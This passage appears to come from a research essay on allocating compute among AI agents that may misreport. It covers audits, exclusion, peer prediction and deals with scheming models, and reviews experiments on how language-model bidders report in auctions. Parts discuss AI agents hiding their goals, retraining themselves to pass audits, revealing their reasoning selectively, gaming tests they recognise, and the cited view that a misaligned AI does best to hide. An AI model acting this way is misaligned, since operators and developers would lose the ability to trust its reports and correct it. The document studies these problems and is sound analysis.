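Agents are also not completely honest in the good equilibrium. The operator can't use the revelation principle to design a mechanism with an honest equilibrium, because that would require knowing the distributions. A strategy-proof rule doesn't require knowing them, but without payments it can't always pick the agent with the highest value.

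Dai and colleagues therefore study a simpler game in which agents may not exaggerate while exclusion can still deter them. After that point they may, but the operator excludes anyone who wins by exaggerating. They show that an equilibrium of this game, combined with sensible objections to estimates, is also an equilibrium of the real game. Agents never exaggerate while they have enough to lose. They may exaggerate near the end, but the operator then audits every win, so each agent can win by exaggerating only once.

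An agent may occasionally report too low a value, giving up a win so that a rival it expects to exaggerate wins, fails the audit and is excluded from later rounds. The agent loses at least c each time it does this, and each rival can be excluded only once, so the expected number of wins that agents give up is at most 2K³/c. For three agents and c = 0.5, the limit is 108 wins.

No mechanism of this kind can eliminate the loss. Dai and colleagues describe a case where one agent always has a value of 2/3, while each of the others usually has a value of 1/3 and has a small chance in each round of having a value of 1. The others expect to receive so little by reporting honestly that they would gain by falsely reporting a value of 1. Any mechanism loses at least (K − 1)/64 in this case, even if the operator knows all the distributions. Whether the unavoidable loss grows in proportion to K or to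 K² is still an open question.

They also show that some auditing is necessary. For two agents with suitable distributions, the loss is at least of order √(T/log T) if the expected number of audits is below a certain constant. The constant in their proof is only about 0.0004 audits over the whole sequence, so the result rules out little more than never auditing. Nobody yet knows whether a fixed number of audits could keep the loss constant, or whether the number must grow with log T.

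### Mistaken audits

Suppose each agent can distort an audit so that its value appears up to 0.05 higher than it is. All agents will then exaggerate by 0.05. An agent with a value of 0.6 reports 0.65 and one with a value of 0.8 reports 0.85, so the resource still goes to the agent with the higher value. Dai and colleagues prove the same bounds for AdaAudit in this case, and the operator doesn't need to know how large the distortion can be. But all agents must be equally able to distort audits. If one could add 0.3 and the others only 0.05, it would win rounds in which its value was not the highest. Dai and colleagues leave unequal abilities for future work.

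Random errors do more damage, because an audit can permanently exclude an honest agent. If each audit has a probability ε of giving an arbitrary result, the good strategies form only an approximate equilibrium. Both the value lost and the most an agent can gain by deviating may include a term of order εK³T log T/c. Dai and colleagues point out that if ε is at most 1/√T, both are of order √T up to logarithmic factors, which is about the same incentive guarantee as artificial currency. For 100,000 rounds, this means an error rate of at most about 0.3 percent.

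The baseline has the same weakness. Suppose an audit flags 5 percent of honest reports, the operator audits 1 percent of wins, and an honest agent wins a third of the rounds. The operator will then exclude that agent after about 6,000 rounds on average, out of 100,000. If exclusion requires two independent audits to flag the same report, an honest agent still has a 57 percent chance of being excluded over the whole sequence. If it requires three, the chance falls to about 4 percent.

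The operator could also replace permanent exclusion with a suspension. In the example with values from 0.5 to 1, a 343-round suspension is enough to deter a lie at a 1 percent audit rate. An honest agent would lose about 100 units if it were suspended by mistake, compared with about 29,000 if it were permanently excluded at the start. Dai and colleagues' bounds don't cover suspensions, and a suspended agent could return and lie again near the end.

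### When agents have little future to lose

Exclusion works only on agents that expect to return and care about it. In a known last round, an agent has no future rounds to lose, so it will exaggerate. In many repeated games, agents that expect everybody to lie in the last round have no reason to be honest in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. AdaAudit avoids this because the operator, not the other agents, carries out the punishment. An agent that wins by lying in the second-to-last round loses its place in the last one. This limits the damage to about one false win per agent.

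An operator can avoid a predictable ending by making the last round random. If trade continues after each round with probability γ, an agent always faces the same expected future, so the operator can use a constant audit rate. Impatience has the same mathematical effect if an agent values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. In either case, an excluded agent loses γ/(1 − γ) rounds' worth of expected gains. With γ at 0.99, an agent that gains 0.29 per round has about 29 units to lose, and the operator must audit 3.5 percent of its wins to be sure of deterring it. With γ at 0.5, the agent would lose only 0.29 through exclusion but could gain as much as 0.59 from a lie in this example, so it would sometimes exaggerate even if it were certain to be caught.

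Developers may replace an AI agent long before the trading relationship ends. Suppose they replace A every 100 rounds, and A doesn't care what happens to its successor. A never has more than about 29 units to lose, so with a 1 percent audit rate, its expected loss from lying is at most about 0.29 units. AdaAudit would overestimate A's possible loss if it counted the rounds until the end of trade, because A will be replaced much sooner. An operator could instead exclude A's owner, so that the successor loses access too. This would deter lies if the owner chose A's reporting policy with its later agents in mind. It would have less effect if A pursued its own goal and expected no benefit from the owner's future trades.

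An excluded agent that can open a new account loses almost nothing, a problem closely related to false identities in auctions. The operator could make newcomers wait. At a 1 percent audit rate, an agent returning under a new name would lose as much from a wait of 343 rounds as from the suspension above, but every honest newcomer would also lose about 100 units. Deposits or ownership checks would spare newcomers this wait, although deposits work only on agents that value credits. Quotas and budgets depend on ownership checks even more, because an agent with two accounts gets 100 claims of urgency instead of 50, or twice the artificial credits, even if it never sends a false report.

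## What an auditor can check about an AI agent

The models of audits and exclusion assume that an auditor can usually find out what a resource was worth to an agent. How well a real auditor can do this depends on what the agent reported. An auditor can check a claim about resource use against a log. To check a claim about an effect, the auditor has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The auditor has no outside record for checking a claim about what an agent wants.

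### Resource use

If A says its job needs 10 processors, the operator can check the cluster's log to see how many the job used, provided A cannot edit the log. But even an accurate log doesn't show how many the job needed, because a job that needs 4 processors can keep another 6 busy with pointless calculations. The operator can catch this by rerunning a random sample of jobs on fewer processors and checking whether they still finish on time.

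Monitoring is harder when the operator is itself an AI agent. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) consider a supervising agent that assigns tasks to other agents and combines their results. The supervisor can ask for records of what the others did, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and checking everything would cancel out much of the benefit of delegating. Rauba and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between hidden actions, which an agent takes after it gets a task, and hidden information, which it had beforehand. Logs can expose hidden actions but reveal much less about hidden information, such as an agent's goal.

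### Effects on other agents

C claimed that A's job would slow its database and reduce the value of its goal by 2 credits. If the operator runs A's job anyway and C's goal ends the night at 18 credits instead of 20, C's claim was exactly right. But the auditor can observe only the 18 and has to estimate the 20. If the auditor estimates 19, which is 5 percent too low, the measured loss is 1 credit, which is 50 percent too low, and C appears to have claimed twice what it lost.

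Suppose the auditor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 credit, and the operator penalises C if its claim exceeds the measured loss by more than 1. The operator then penalises an honest claim of 2 about 16 percent of the time and a false claim of 4 about 84 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, the rates are 31 and 69 percent. Only the difference between the two rates discourages lying, and it falls from 68 to 38 percentage points, so the penalty has to be almost 80 percent larger to have the same effect.

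When A's job runs often, the operator can improve the estimate by choosing its nights at random. If the value of C's goal varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 3, comparing 18 nights with the job and 18 without gives a standard error of about 1. Without random choice, A's job might run mostly on busy nights, and the auditor would blame A for the extra traffic. Random choice also produces evidence when the operator believes C and would normally turn A away. However, C bears the real losses on those nights, and the method can't help with a job that runs only once.

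An auditor may establish from these database measurements that A's job makes queries 8 percent slower. But the loss C claims also depends on its goal, so the same slowdown could cost C 2 credits or 0.2. C could report its actual loss afterward, but the operator would have to check that report too.

### Goals

The best evidence about an agent's goal is what the agent has given up for it. If A refused a similar block at 6 credits last week, its claim that a block is worth 10 tonight needs an explanation, such as a more urgent job. But an agent that knows the operator keeps these records can overpay to create a misleading one. If a reputation for valuing blocks highly would gain A 3 credits on each of the next 20 nights, A would profit from overpaying by 10 tonight to build that reputation.

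Choices in a test are less informative than choices with real stakes. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out that developers put models in many hypothetical situations to see what they do. A model may therefore reasonably suspect that an offer is a test, and it may choose its response to influence what the testers see.

An operator can also ask many copies of an agent the same question in different words and compare the answers. This works well for catching improvised lies, because copies that cannot communicate will invent different deadlines or purposes for the job. But it is unlikely to catch a lie that every copy has been instructed to tell, such as claiming twice the true value, because the answers will agree.

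Inconsistent answers don't prove dishonesty either. *Agenda*, an essay on how people could trade with partly misaligned AIs, suggests that a current language model may be better described as a system that can run various personas than as an agent with a well-defined utility function. If A's stated value ranges from 2 to 20 depending on how the question is worded, there may be no true value for an audit to find, and the operator would then be penalizing A more or less at random.

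Inspecting the model itself would be more direct. An auditor with access can read all of a model's parameters, but Rauba and colleagues explain that it is difficult to work out what they compute together. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Rauba and colleagues, though, the explanation a supervisor receives is typically composed afterwards, and an agent may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all. The researchers expect inspection to become harder if models do more of their reasoning in internal states instead of text.

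Their argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't supply the error rate an operator needs to set a penalty. That rate may also change once penalties depend on agents' written reasoning, because owners would then have a reason to train their agents to reveal less in it. For now, it seems wiser to use written reasoning and internals to decide which agents to investigate than to treat either as proof of a false report.

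### Rewarding agents for predicting other reports

When several agents have seen evidence about the same fact, an operator can check their reports against one another. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, propose a method called *peer prediction*, which pays each agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report. It was intended for product reviews, but it also suits some claims about effects.

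Suppose C and another agent, D, each test A's job once on a copy of the database. Half of such jobs are heavy and half are light. A test shows a slowdown 85 percent of the time if the job is heavy and 45 percent of the time if it is light. These probabilities come from Miller and colleagues' example about product quality.

The probability that D sees a slowdown is 0.712 if C sees one and 0.536 if C does not. A simple reward for agreement would therefore fail, because C would do best to report a slowdown whatever it saw.

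Under peer prediction, the operator uses C's report to work out the probability of each report D could send. C's score is the natural logarithm of the probability of the report that D actually sends:

| C's report | Score if D reports a slowdown | Score if D reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| No slowdown | −0.62 | −0.77 |

Suppose C sees no slowdown and D is honest. If C reports this, its expected score is

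0.536 × (−0.62) + 0.464 × (−0.77) = −0.69.

If C falsely reports a slowdown, its expected score is −0.76. Honesty is also better when C does see a slowdown, because a logarithmic score is highest on average when the probabilities match what the agent believes. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium.

The scores are in arbitrary units, so the operator can multiply them by any positive number or add a constant without changing which report is best. The scale matters because C has its own reason to want A turned away. If a false report of a slowdown would gain C 2 credits, the operator has to pay about 29 credits per unit of score to outweigh that gain. At that rate, an honest agent that reports a slowdown gets 26 credits less if D reports none than if D agrees. C may decide that the risk is not worth taking.

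The operator also has to know the probabilities in the example. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, avoids this requirement by asking each agent what it saw and what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the agents predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. Agents also earn points for accurate predictions.

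Suppose a large group of agents tests a light job. If they are honest, 55 percent report no slowdown, but the average prediction for that answer is 37.5 percent, so the answer scores ln(0.55/0.375), or about 0.38. The agents that saw no slowdown consider that result more likely than the others do, so they expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts. Honest reporting is again an equilibrium. The agents must still share beliefs about how often tests show a slowdown, but the operator doesn't need to know those beliefs.

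### Where these comparisons fail

Both methods also have equilibria in which the reports contain no information. In peer prediction, suppose C and D always report a slowdown without running the test. Each then scores −0.34, and neither can gain by changing its report. They score higher than if both were honest, when they would average −0.63, and they save the resources the test would use. In the truth serum, if everybody answers by tossing a coin and predicts an even split, every answer scores zero and nobody gains by being honest.

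An operator could mix in a few cases where it already knows the answer and score the agents against that answer. Agents that cannot tell which cases these are would then lose by always giving the same answer. Miller and colleagues similarly suggest that an operator with its own information could simply pay agents for predicting it.

Copies of one model cause a different problem, because peer prediction assumes that the agents' errors are independent given the true state of the job. A single report of a slowdown raises the probability that the job is heavy from 50 to 65 percent, and a matching report from an independent agent raises it to 78 percent. But if D is a copy of C that makes exactly the same errors, its report leaves the probability at 65 percent.

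The scores can discourage an agent from correcting a shared mistake. Suppose copies of C's model tend to mistake a routine backup for a slowdown. If C notices the mistake but expects D to miss it, C scores higher by reporting a slowdown anyway (−0.34) than by correcting the error (−0.62). Copies can also arrive at the same lie without communicating, because they reason alike. An operator should therefore compare agents built on different models where it can, although models trained on similar data may still share some errors.

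Neither method helps much in checking what an agent reports about its goals. A's goal may be unrelated to B's, and then A's report about its own goal doesn't help to predict B's report. The operator would calculate the same probabilities whatever A reported, so A would get the same score. Copies of A could help to predict one another's reports, but they share A's reason to exaggerate.

### Agents that change their goals

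Suppose an auditor could read agents' goals perfectly, and the operator gave the block free to whichever agent valued it most. Agent A values it at 10 and agent B at 7. B could change its own goal, or have its owner retrain it, so that it really did value the block at 11. The audit would confirm the new value, and B would get the block. A more accurate audit would make this more likely to work. Judged by the agents' original goals, B gains something worth 7, but the total value falls from 10 to 7.

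The second-price rule is much less vulnerable to a change of goal. B would have to pay 10 for a block worth 7 under its original goal, a loss of 3 by that measure. A change of goal affects the auction only through B's report, and under this rule B cannot gain by sending a different report. The danger is greatest when audits replace payments, or when agents bargain over how much weight a shared system should give each of their goals.

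Theorists have debated this problem in discussions of how AI agents could merge. One proposal was for an agent to prove what code it runs by letting the other side watch its replacement being built. A critic objected that an agent might first claim to suffer greatly from an unequal split, then rewrite itself to make the claim true before offering the proof.

One reply was that the agents should base the agreement on their original goals, which they could infer from records of how each was trained. A very capable AI might already have a good idea of the other's real goal. The critic doubted this, because an agent can put as much intelligence into hiding its goal as an equally capable rival puts into finding it. Its earlier behaviour may not reveal the real goal either, since a sincere change of goal can look the same as better concealment. Another participant suggested that AIs might learn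 to reveal their internals to each other verifiably. That would expose a false claim about a current goal, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had adopted that goal for the negotiation.

A market operator can require owners to deposit a copy of each model before they learn the allocation rule, and can test that copy if a later claim looks suspicious. Forethought's draft policy already asks developers to save the weights of deployed models so that they can compensate the models later, and auditors could use the same archive. However, an old copy can't show whether an owner changed an agent's goal to win resources or because the owner had new work for the agent. It also doesn't help if the owner chose an exaggerated goal from the start.

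The problem also arises outside markets for compute. Andrew Critch studied how a machine with several owners should balance their goals when the owners hold different beliefs. MIRI, the AI research institute where he worked, said future work should develop methods that either reward owners for describing their goals honestly or withstand attempts to game them.

### What counts as a penalty for an AI

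An operator can penalize an agent for misreporting by taking its deposit, withholding resources or cutting off its access. Which penalty works depends on what the agent wants. If an agent wants only to finish tonight's job, losing spare credits or being shut out tomorrow won't deter it. The operator can deter it only by threatening to withhold the resources it needs tonight, so it must audit the agent before the job is finished.

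It may also be unclear who bears the penalty. According to Forethought, one AI individual could be a model's weights, one instance with a particular prompt, or a larger system of many instances. If an instance lies and shuts down an hour later, a fine on its account may matter only to the owner, as with an agent that its developers are about to replace.

An operator can test whether its agents respond to a penalty by announcing penalties of different sizes and checking whether the agents' reports change. The simulated electricity traders in Shao and colleagues' study responded to the size of a penalty, but they learned by trial and error over many rounds. A language model that reads about a penalty once may not react the same way.

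Retraining or deletion might be a severe loss for an AI that wants to keep its goal. But threatening these penalties can encourage lying if developers also use them against AIs that admit to an unwelcome goal. Suppose an AI loses 100 if it admits its goal and 100 if an audit exposes its lie, and audits expose half of all lies. It then loses only 50 on average by lying, so it lies. To make honesty worthwhile, the operator has to punish false reports more heavily than true ones it dislikes. *Agenda* argues that a misaligned AI's best option today is probably to hide, because no mechanism exists for it to do anything else.

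### Whether each side can trust the other

An AI that offers to report its real goal in return for payment must also trust the developer to pay. *Making deals with early schemers* treats people's difficulty in making credible promises as the main obstacle to such deals. A developer can offer more to compensate for the AI's doubt, but only up to a point, because an implausibly large offer may make the AI more suspicious. If an AI would accept a guaranteed payment of 100 but sees only a 40 percent chance of being paid, the developer must offer 250. If the size of that offer lowers the AI's estimate to 30 percent, the offer is worth only 75 to it.

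Forethought notes that an AI has reason to doubt what its developer tells it, because it may be in an experiment, a customer may be impersonating the developer, no law protects AIs from fraud, and developers have directly or indirectly selected everything the AI has seen. Forethought's draft policy would reserve a pair of markers for statements that the developer promises not to falsify, apart from two narrow exceptions. The developer would block others from using the markers, log every use and publish a quarterly report on whether it had kept to the policy.

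This could help only if the AI believes the policy is real. Forethought presents the policy as a rough draft, and it conflicts with research that depends on deceiving models. Developers learn how an AI behaves by showing it false situations, and each false offer gives later AIs another reason to distrust genuine ones. As a compromise, the draft prohibits false offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy or are confused about it, again with an exception for some safety tests. If a model understands the policy, the draft doesn't prohibit making it false offers that lack the markers.

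Negotiating also risks exposing the AI's private information. The developer remembers what it learned in a failed negotiation, while the AI by default forgets that the negotiation took place. *Agenda* proposes that each side appoint an AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate in a sealed environment and publish only the result, and the two sides would then erase the delegates' memories. *Agenda* acknowledges that the result can still reveal private information. If A's delegate agrees to pay 9, for example, everybody learns that A valued the deal at 9 or more.

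Developers cannot yet check many of the things an AI might promise, such as not sabotaging safety research. *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying the AI's money to a foundation whose trustees represent its interests. The foundation would hold most of it until better tools could establish whether the AI had kept its side of the deal, and the developer would have to keep the AI's weights and records of its actions until then. Waiting can make an audit more accurate, but it weakens the incentive for an AI that strongly prefers to have resources now. The essay is cautiously optimistic, partly because the AI would then have a stake in a future that people still control.

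There are good reasons to be sceptical about deals between developers and AIs. An AI that knows enough about AI research to recognise a genuine offer probably also knows which parts of its work the developer can't check. A single company may lack the authority to promise what the AI wants, such as secure property rights. If developers pay AIs according to the harm they could do, AIs have a reason to acquire threatening abilities or pretend to have them. *Agenda* calls the line between trade and threats blurry and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

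Agents without stable preferences are hardest to include. *Making deals with early schemers* warns that an AI may accept a deal in one conversation and fail to act on it in others, or may have one persona that schemes and another that only seeks immediate reward. The essay suggests paying only AIs that are actually scheming and able to help, which again requires an audit of their goals. Under the proposal in *Agenda*, an organisation could hold resources in trust for an AI that cannot yet say what it wants. The trustees could wait for better evidence, but until then they would have to guess what the AI wants, and another persona of the same AI might disagree with their choice.

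## How language-model agents report in practice

The proof that a second-price auction is strategy-proof applies to bidders that maximise their payoff. A language model generates its bid as text, and its training doesn't guarantee that the bid will maximise its payoff. Researchers have therefore told language models what an item is worth to them, had them bid in auctions where honesty is the best strategy, and compared the bids with those values.

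### Bids in sealed and clock auctions

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in seven auction formats. In each auction, three copies of one model, all instructed to maximise their expected profit, competed for a single item. They received no feedback from earlier auctions. In the simplest formats, each bidder's value for the item was a random amount between $0 and $49. In others, the bidders' values shared a common component, but each bidder still knew its own value.

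Some of the formats were ascending clock auctions, in which the price rises in small steps, each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave, and the last one remaining pays the price at which the runner-up left. Bidders can see when others leave in an open clock auction but not in a closed one. A bidder should leave when the price reaches the item's value to that bidder. It should bid that value in a sealed second-price auction, while the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction with three bidders is two thirds of it.

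The table shows the average distance between the actual bids and these benchmarks, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. Each sealed-bid figure for the models is based on 87 to 291 bids, and each clock figure on 46 to 114. A dash marks formats with fewer than 30 usable bids.

| Format | People | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
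| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 53.1 |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | – | 1.3 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | – | – | 0.8 | 5.7 | – |

GPT-5 mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly its value in the second-price auctions. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was off by more than half the average value. The other three fell in between, with errors about as large as people's.

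Shah and colleagues estimated the human figures by fitting a simple model of bidding to summary statistics, which are mostly what published experiments report, and simulating bids from it. They therefore rely more on the order of the formats than on the exact distances. People find first-price auctions harder than second-price ones, and sealed-bid auctions harder than clock auctions. When the five formats are compared in pairs, the order of difficulty for GPT-4o matches the human order in eight of the ten pairs. For Llama 3 8B, the human order is reversed in all three pairs with enough bids to compare.

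Language models' bidding errors often go in the opposite direction from people's. In one experiment with people on second-price auctions, 67 percent of bids were above the bidder's value and 6 percent were below it. Among the models' bids that were off by more than 2 percent, 81 percent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly overbid, as people do.

GPT-5 mini was less accurate in auctions where the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of that value. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay, so a good bidder has to allow for this. GPT-5 mini's bids were 15 percent from the benchmark under the second-price rule and 30 percent under the first-price rule. An operator selling a dataset of uncertain quality therefore cannot assume that a model will bid as well for it as for a block of compute.

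### Why the clock makes honesty easier to recognise

In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed a stricter form of strategy-proofness. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever an agent could depart from the truthful strategy, the worst outcome of staying truthful is at least as good as the best outcome of departing.

Suppose A values a block of compute at 10 credits and the clock shows 6. Leaving now gains A nothing, and staying with a plan to leave at 10 gains it nothing at worst, so staying is obviously at least as good. Once the price reaches 10, leaving is the obvious choice, because staying can at best get A the block for what it is worth.

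In a sealed second-price auction, A has to bid before it learns anything about its rivals' bids. If it bids its true value of 10, the worst outcome is a payoff of 0, for instance if a rival bids 12. If it bids 8 and its rivals bid nothing, it gets the block free and gains 10. The worst outcome of honesty is therefore worse than the best outcome of underbidding, so the auction is not obviously strategy-proof. A bid of 10 still does at least as well as 8 against any set of rival bids, but A has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

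*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) describes an easier way to find the honest bid in a sealed auction. Suppose bids are in whole credits and A loses ties. Raising A's bid from 7 to 8 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is 7, and then A gains 3 credits. Raising it from 12 to 13 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is 12, and then A loses 2 credits. By comparing neighbouring bids, A arrives at 10 or 11, which are equally good because it loses ties. Comparing 10 with 7 directly would require A to consider rival bids of 7, 8 and 9.

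*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether the clock helps language models. It again used three bidders with independent values from $0 to $49, and bidders could not see on the clock when rivals left. The table gives the average bid minus the bidder's value, with 150 sealed bids per model.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
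| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

Overbids and underbids cancel out in these averages, but the clock auction also removed most of the very large errors, some of which had been $10 to $20. Bidders that left the clock auction left within about a dollar of their value on average. Claude's exits were about equally accurate whether or not its written explanation included the rule for when to leave.

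Obvious strategy-proofness may not explain all of this improvement. A clock also gives the agent a simple yes-or-no question and displays the price next to the agent's own value. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which seeing a clock and learning when rivals dropped out each improved bidding, while deciding step by step had no significant additional effect.

Merely describing a sealed auction as a clock auction is less reliable. Shah and colleagues told models to treat a sealed bid as the price at which they would automatically leave the auction. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 percent, but Gemini's rose from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. Claude's error fell slightly, from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, but the share of its bids within 2 percent of its value dropped from 28 to 7 percent.

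### Changing the explanation

Zhu and colleagues also changed only the text explaining the sealed auction. On average across the four models in the last table, bids were about $3.20 away from the true value with the standard description. Adding a short statement that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not how much it pays, reduced the error to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. Both improvements were statistically significant in the main comparisons, but narrowly missed the usual threshold after a correction for all 20 changes they tried.

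More reasoning did not always help. Asking the agents to predict what others would bid raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. Telling them to be risk-averse raised it to $4.71, although a bidder in this auction should bid honestly whatever its attitude to risk.

The researchers found similar effects in *deferred acceptance*, a procedure for assigning students to schools. Students apply to schools in the order of their submitted rankings, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants. A rejected student applies to the next school on their list. The procedure is strategy-proof for students, and an operator could use it to assign agents to slots on a cluster.

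Four agents ranked four schools in each of about 50 trials. The prompt contained the agent's true ranking, so an honest agent only had to copy it, not calculate it. The four models still put an average of 4.2 percent of the pairs of schools in the wrong order. The figure fell to 0.2 percent when the instructions included an explanation that a rejection only sends an applicant to its next choice, and rose to 7.8 percent when they included a request to think one step ahead.

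In an obviously strategy-proof version, agents answered questions about one school at a time. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors in 188 and 179 decisions, respectively, but Claude made 16 in 194. An obviously strategy-proof format therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will report truthfully.

### More capable models

GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 bid within $0.03 of their values on average when given the standard description of the sealed second-price auction. Zhu and colleagues then described the same auction differently, telling each bidder that its "price to win" was the highest bid of any other player, and that it would win and pay this price if it bid more. Economists had designed such descriptions hoping to help people see that bidding their true value is the best strategy.

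GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to report truthfully. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. Claude Sonnet 5 had been exactly truthful, but its average error rose to $8.70. In 145 plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, where a bidder should offer two thirds of its value, although the auction it was bidding in was not first-price.

This result matters more for current systems than the errors of GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B, because it shows that a capable model can pass a test and then fail a paraphrase of it. Claude Sonnet 5 also dropped out of a clock auction at prices that were an average of $2.12 away from its value under one wording and $0.49 away under another.

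### Efficient outcomes can hide false reports

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran second-price auctions with three bidders that valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. They held 30 auctions with each of two models from Meta. The bidder with the highest value won all 60 auctions, but it bid exactly 90, its true value, in one auction with Llama 3.1 8B and in all 30 with Llama 4 Scout.

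The winning bids from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged about 89, so they were often close to the truth. If the bidder with a value of 65 bid honestly, any of these bids would have won at the same price, so the misreporting harmed no one. But if that bidder's value had been 85, a bid of 75 would have lost to an agent that valued the item less. An operator that checks only who wins can miss misreporting until two values are close.

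Requiring exact truth is also a strict test, since it treats a bid of 89 the same as a bid of 75. It would be better to report the distribution of errors and the payoff lost to each one. Llama 4 Scout's perfect score over 30 trials does not rule out a failure rate of up to about 10 percent, even if the trials were independent. All the trials used the same value, so they show little about how the model bids with other values.

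Albayaydh and Zhao disclose that their first run with Llama 4 Scout made the model look less truthful than it was. Their software took the first number in each reply as the bid, but the model often began with numbered reasoning steps, so a reply that started with "1." could count as a bid of 1. They corrected the software to read the last number and repeated the experiment. They report that the error did not affect Llama 3.1 8B, but they did not save full auction transcripts, so this is hard for others to check.

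Zhu and colleagues found that an earlier version of their software had matched exits in the clock auctions to the wrong bidders, which exaggerated the errors of the more capable models about tenfold. In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-5 mini stated the right strategy immediately but never worked through the price steps, so the software recorded no bids. An operator that penalises false reports needs to rule out failures like these before it blames an agent.

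The two Llama models are small and old by current standards, and both come from the same developer. Their results show that models can behave differently under the same strategy-proof rule, but not how often today's strongest models misreport.

### When a false report pays

A model may bid honestly in a second-price auction because honesty is most profitable there. Testing the same model under different rules gives the best evidence on this. GPT-5 mini bid its full value under the second-price rule and two thirds of its value under the first-price rule, which are the bids recommended in auction theory. Bidding below value in a first-price auction is ordinary strategy and need not be deceptive. But the result suggests that this model's truthful bids depend on the payment rule, so an operator shouldn't expect them to continue under a rule that rewards exaggeration.

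*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines two matching procedures in which an agent can gain by submitting a false ranking. Under the Boston mechanism, schools first admit applicants who ranked them first, so a student rejected by its first choice may find its second choice already full. Agents that misreported often got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have got by reporting truthfully. Under EADA, a more complicated variant of deferred acceptance, misreporting often left agents worse off. The experiment could not distinguish agents that misunderstood the procedure from those that tried too hard to manipulate it.

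In these experiments, agents had instructions to maximise a payoff and a choice of actions. The experiments didn't test agents like C, which could make a false claim about harm to its database to stop a rival's job, or agents that had acquired their own goals in training. The results are therefore better evidence of whether models can recognise a profitable report than of whether they would deceive an operator to protect something they want.

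### Separating the causes

Misunderstanding is the best-supported explanation for most of the false bids in second-price auctions, because a bidder acting alone cannot profit from them. Before bidding, the weaker models wrote plans, many of which recommended bidding just below the true value to "keep a profit margin", which would make sense if the winner paid its own bid. GPT-4o planned to underbid in 60 to 68 percent of cases under first-, second- and third-price rules, and its bids averaged 82 to 88 percent of its value under all three. In a third-price auction with three bidders, the equilibrium bid is twice the bidder's value, so these bids were far too low.

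These plans predict the bids well, but they are a poor test of understanding. The short statement about winning and paying made bids more accurate, yet none of the 600 plans the agents wrote after reading it repeated the point. An instruction to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2 to 43 percent but did not clearly improve the bids.

Models and people find the same formats hard. This could be because the models imitate human bidders, or because those formats demand more reasoning. Most of the models underbid where people overbid, which is evidence against close imitation. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) provides more. Its agents were sellers setting a minimum price in second-price auctions. For each of three models, 40 agents with the demographic profiles of real participants played 60 rounds. The standard deviation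 of their prices was between 7.6 and 11.7, compared with 23.2 for people. Showing the agents records of human choices narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

Models might instead imitate what people write. It makes sense to offer less than something is worth when haggling or bidding in a first-price auction, and a model could plausibly have learned this advice from writing about those settings and applied it too widely. This would be both imitation and misunderstanding, and the experiments do not separate these two explanations.

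An operator could test whether agents lie for profit by giving them the same values under two rules, one strategy-proof and one that rewards a particular lie by a known amount. Agents that misreport under both rules probably misunderstand something. If they lie only under the second rule, and more often as the gain increases, they are probably responding to the incentive. The operator could then announce audits and see whether the lies stop.

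### Choosing and testing a rule

A proof of strategy-proofness covers agents that maximise the payoff assumed in the proof. For any other agent, the operator has to measure what the agent reports. The incentive to correct a mistake can be weak. In Zhu and colleagues' auction, a bidder with a value of $30 who bids $3.30 too little loses only about 13 cents on average, out of an expected profit of $3.75, if its rivals are honest. Training on profits alone might take a long time to remove such an error.

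Small errors can still misallocate resources when different models compete. If an agent based on Gemma values a block at $32 and one based on Claude 3.5 Haiku values it at $28, and each makes its model's average sealed-bid error, they would bid $26.70 and $27.50, and the agent with the lower value would win. Shah and colleagues ran auctions only among copies of the same model, as did Albayaydh and Zhao, so their experiments could not reveal this problem.

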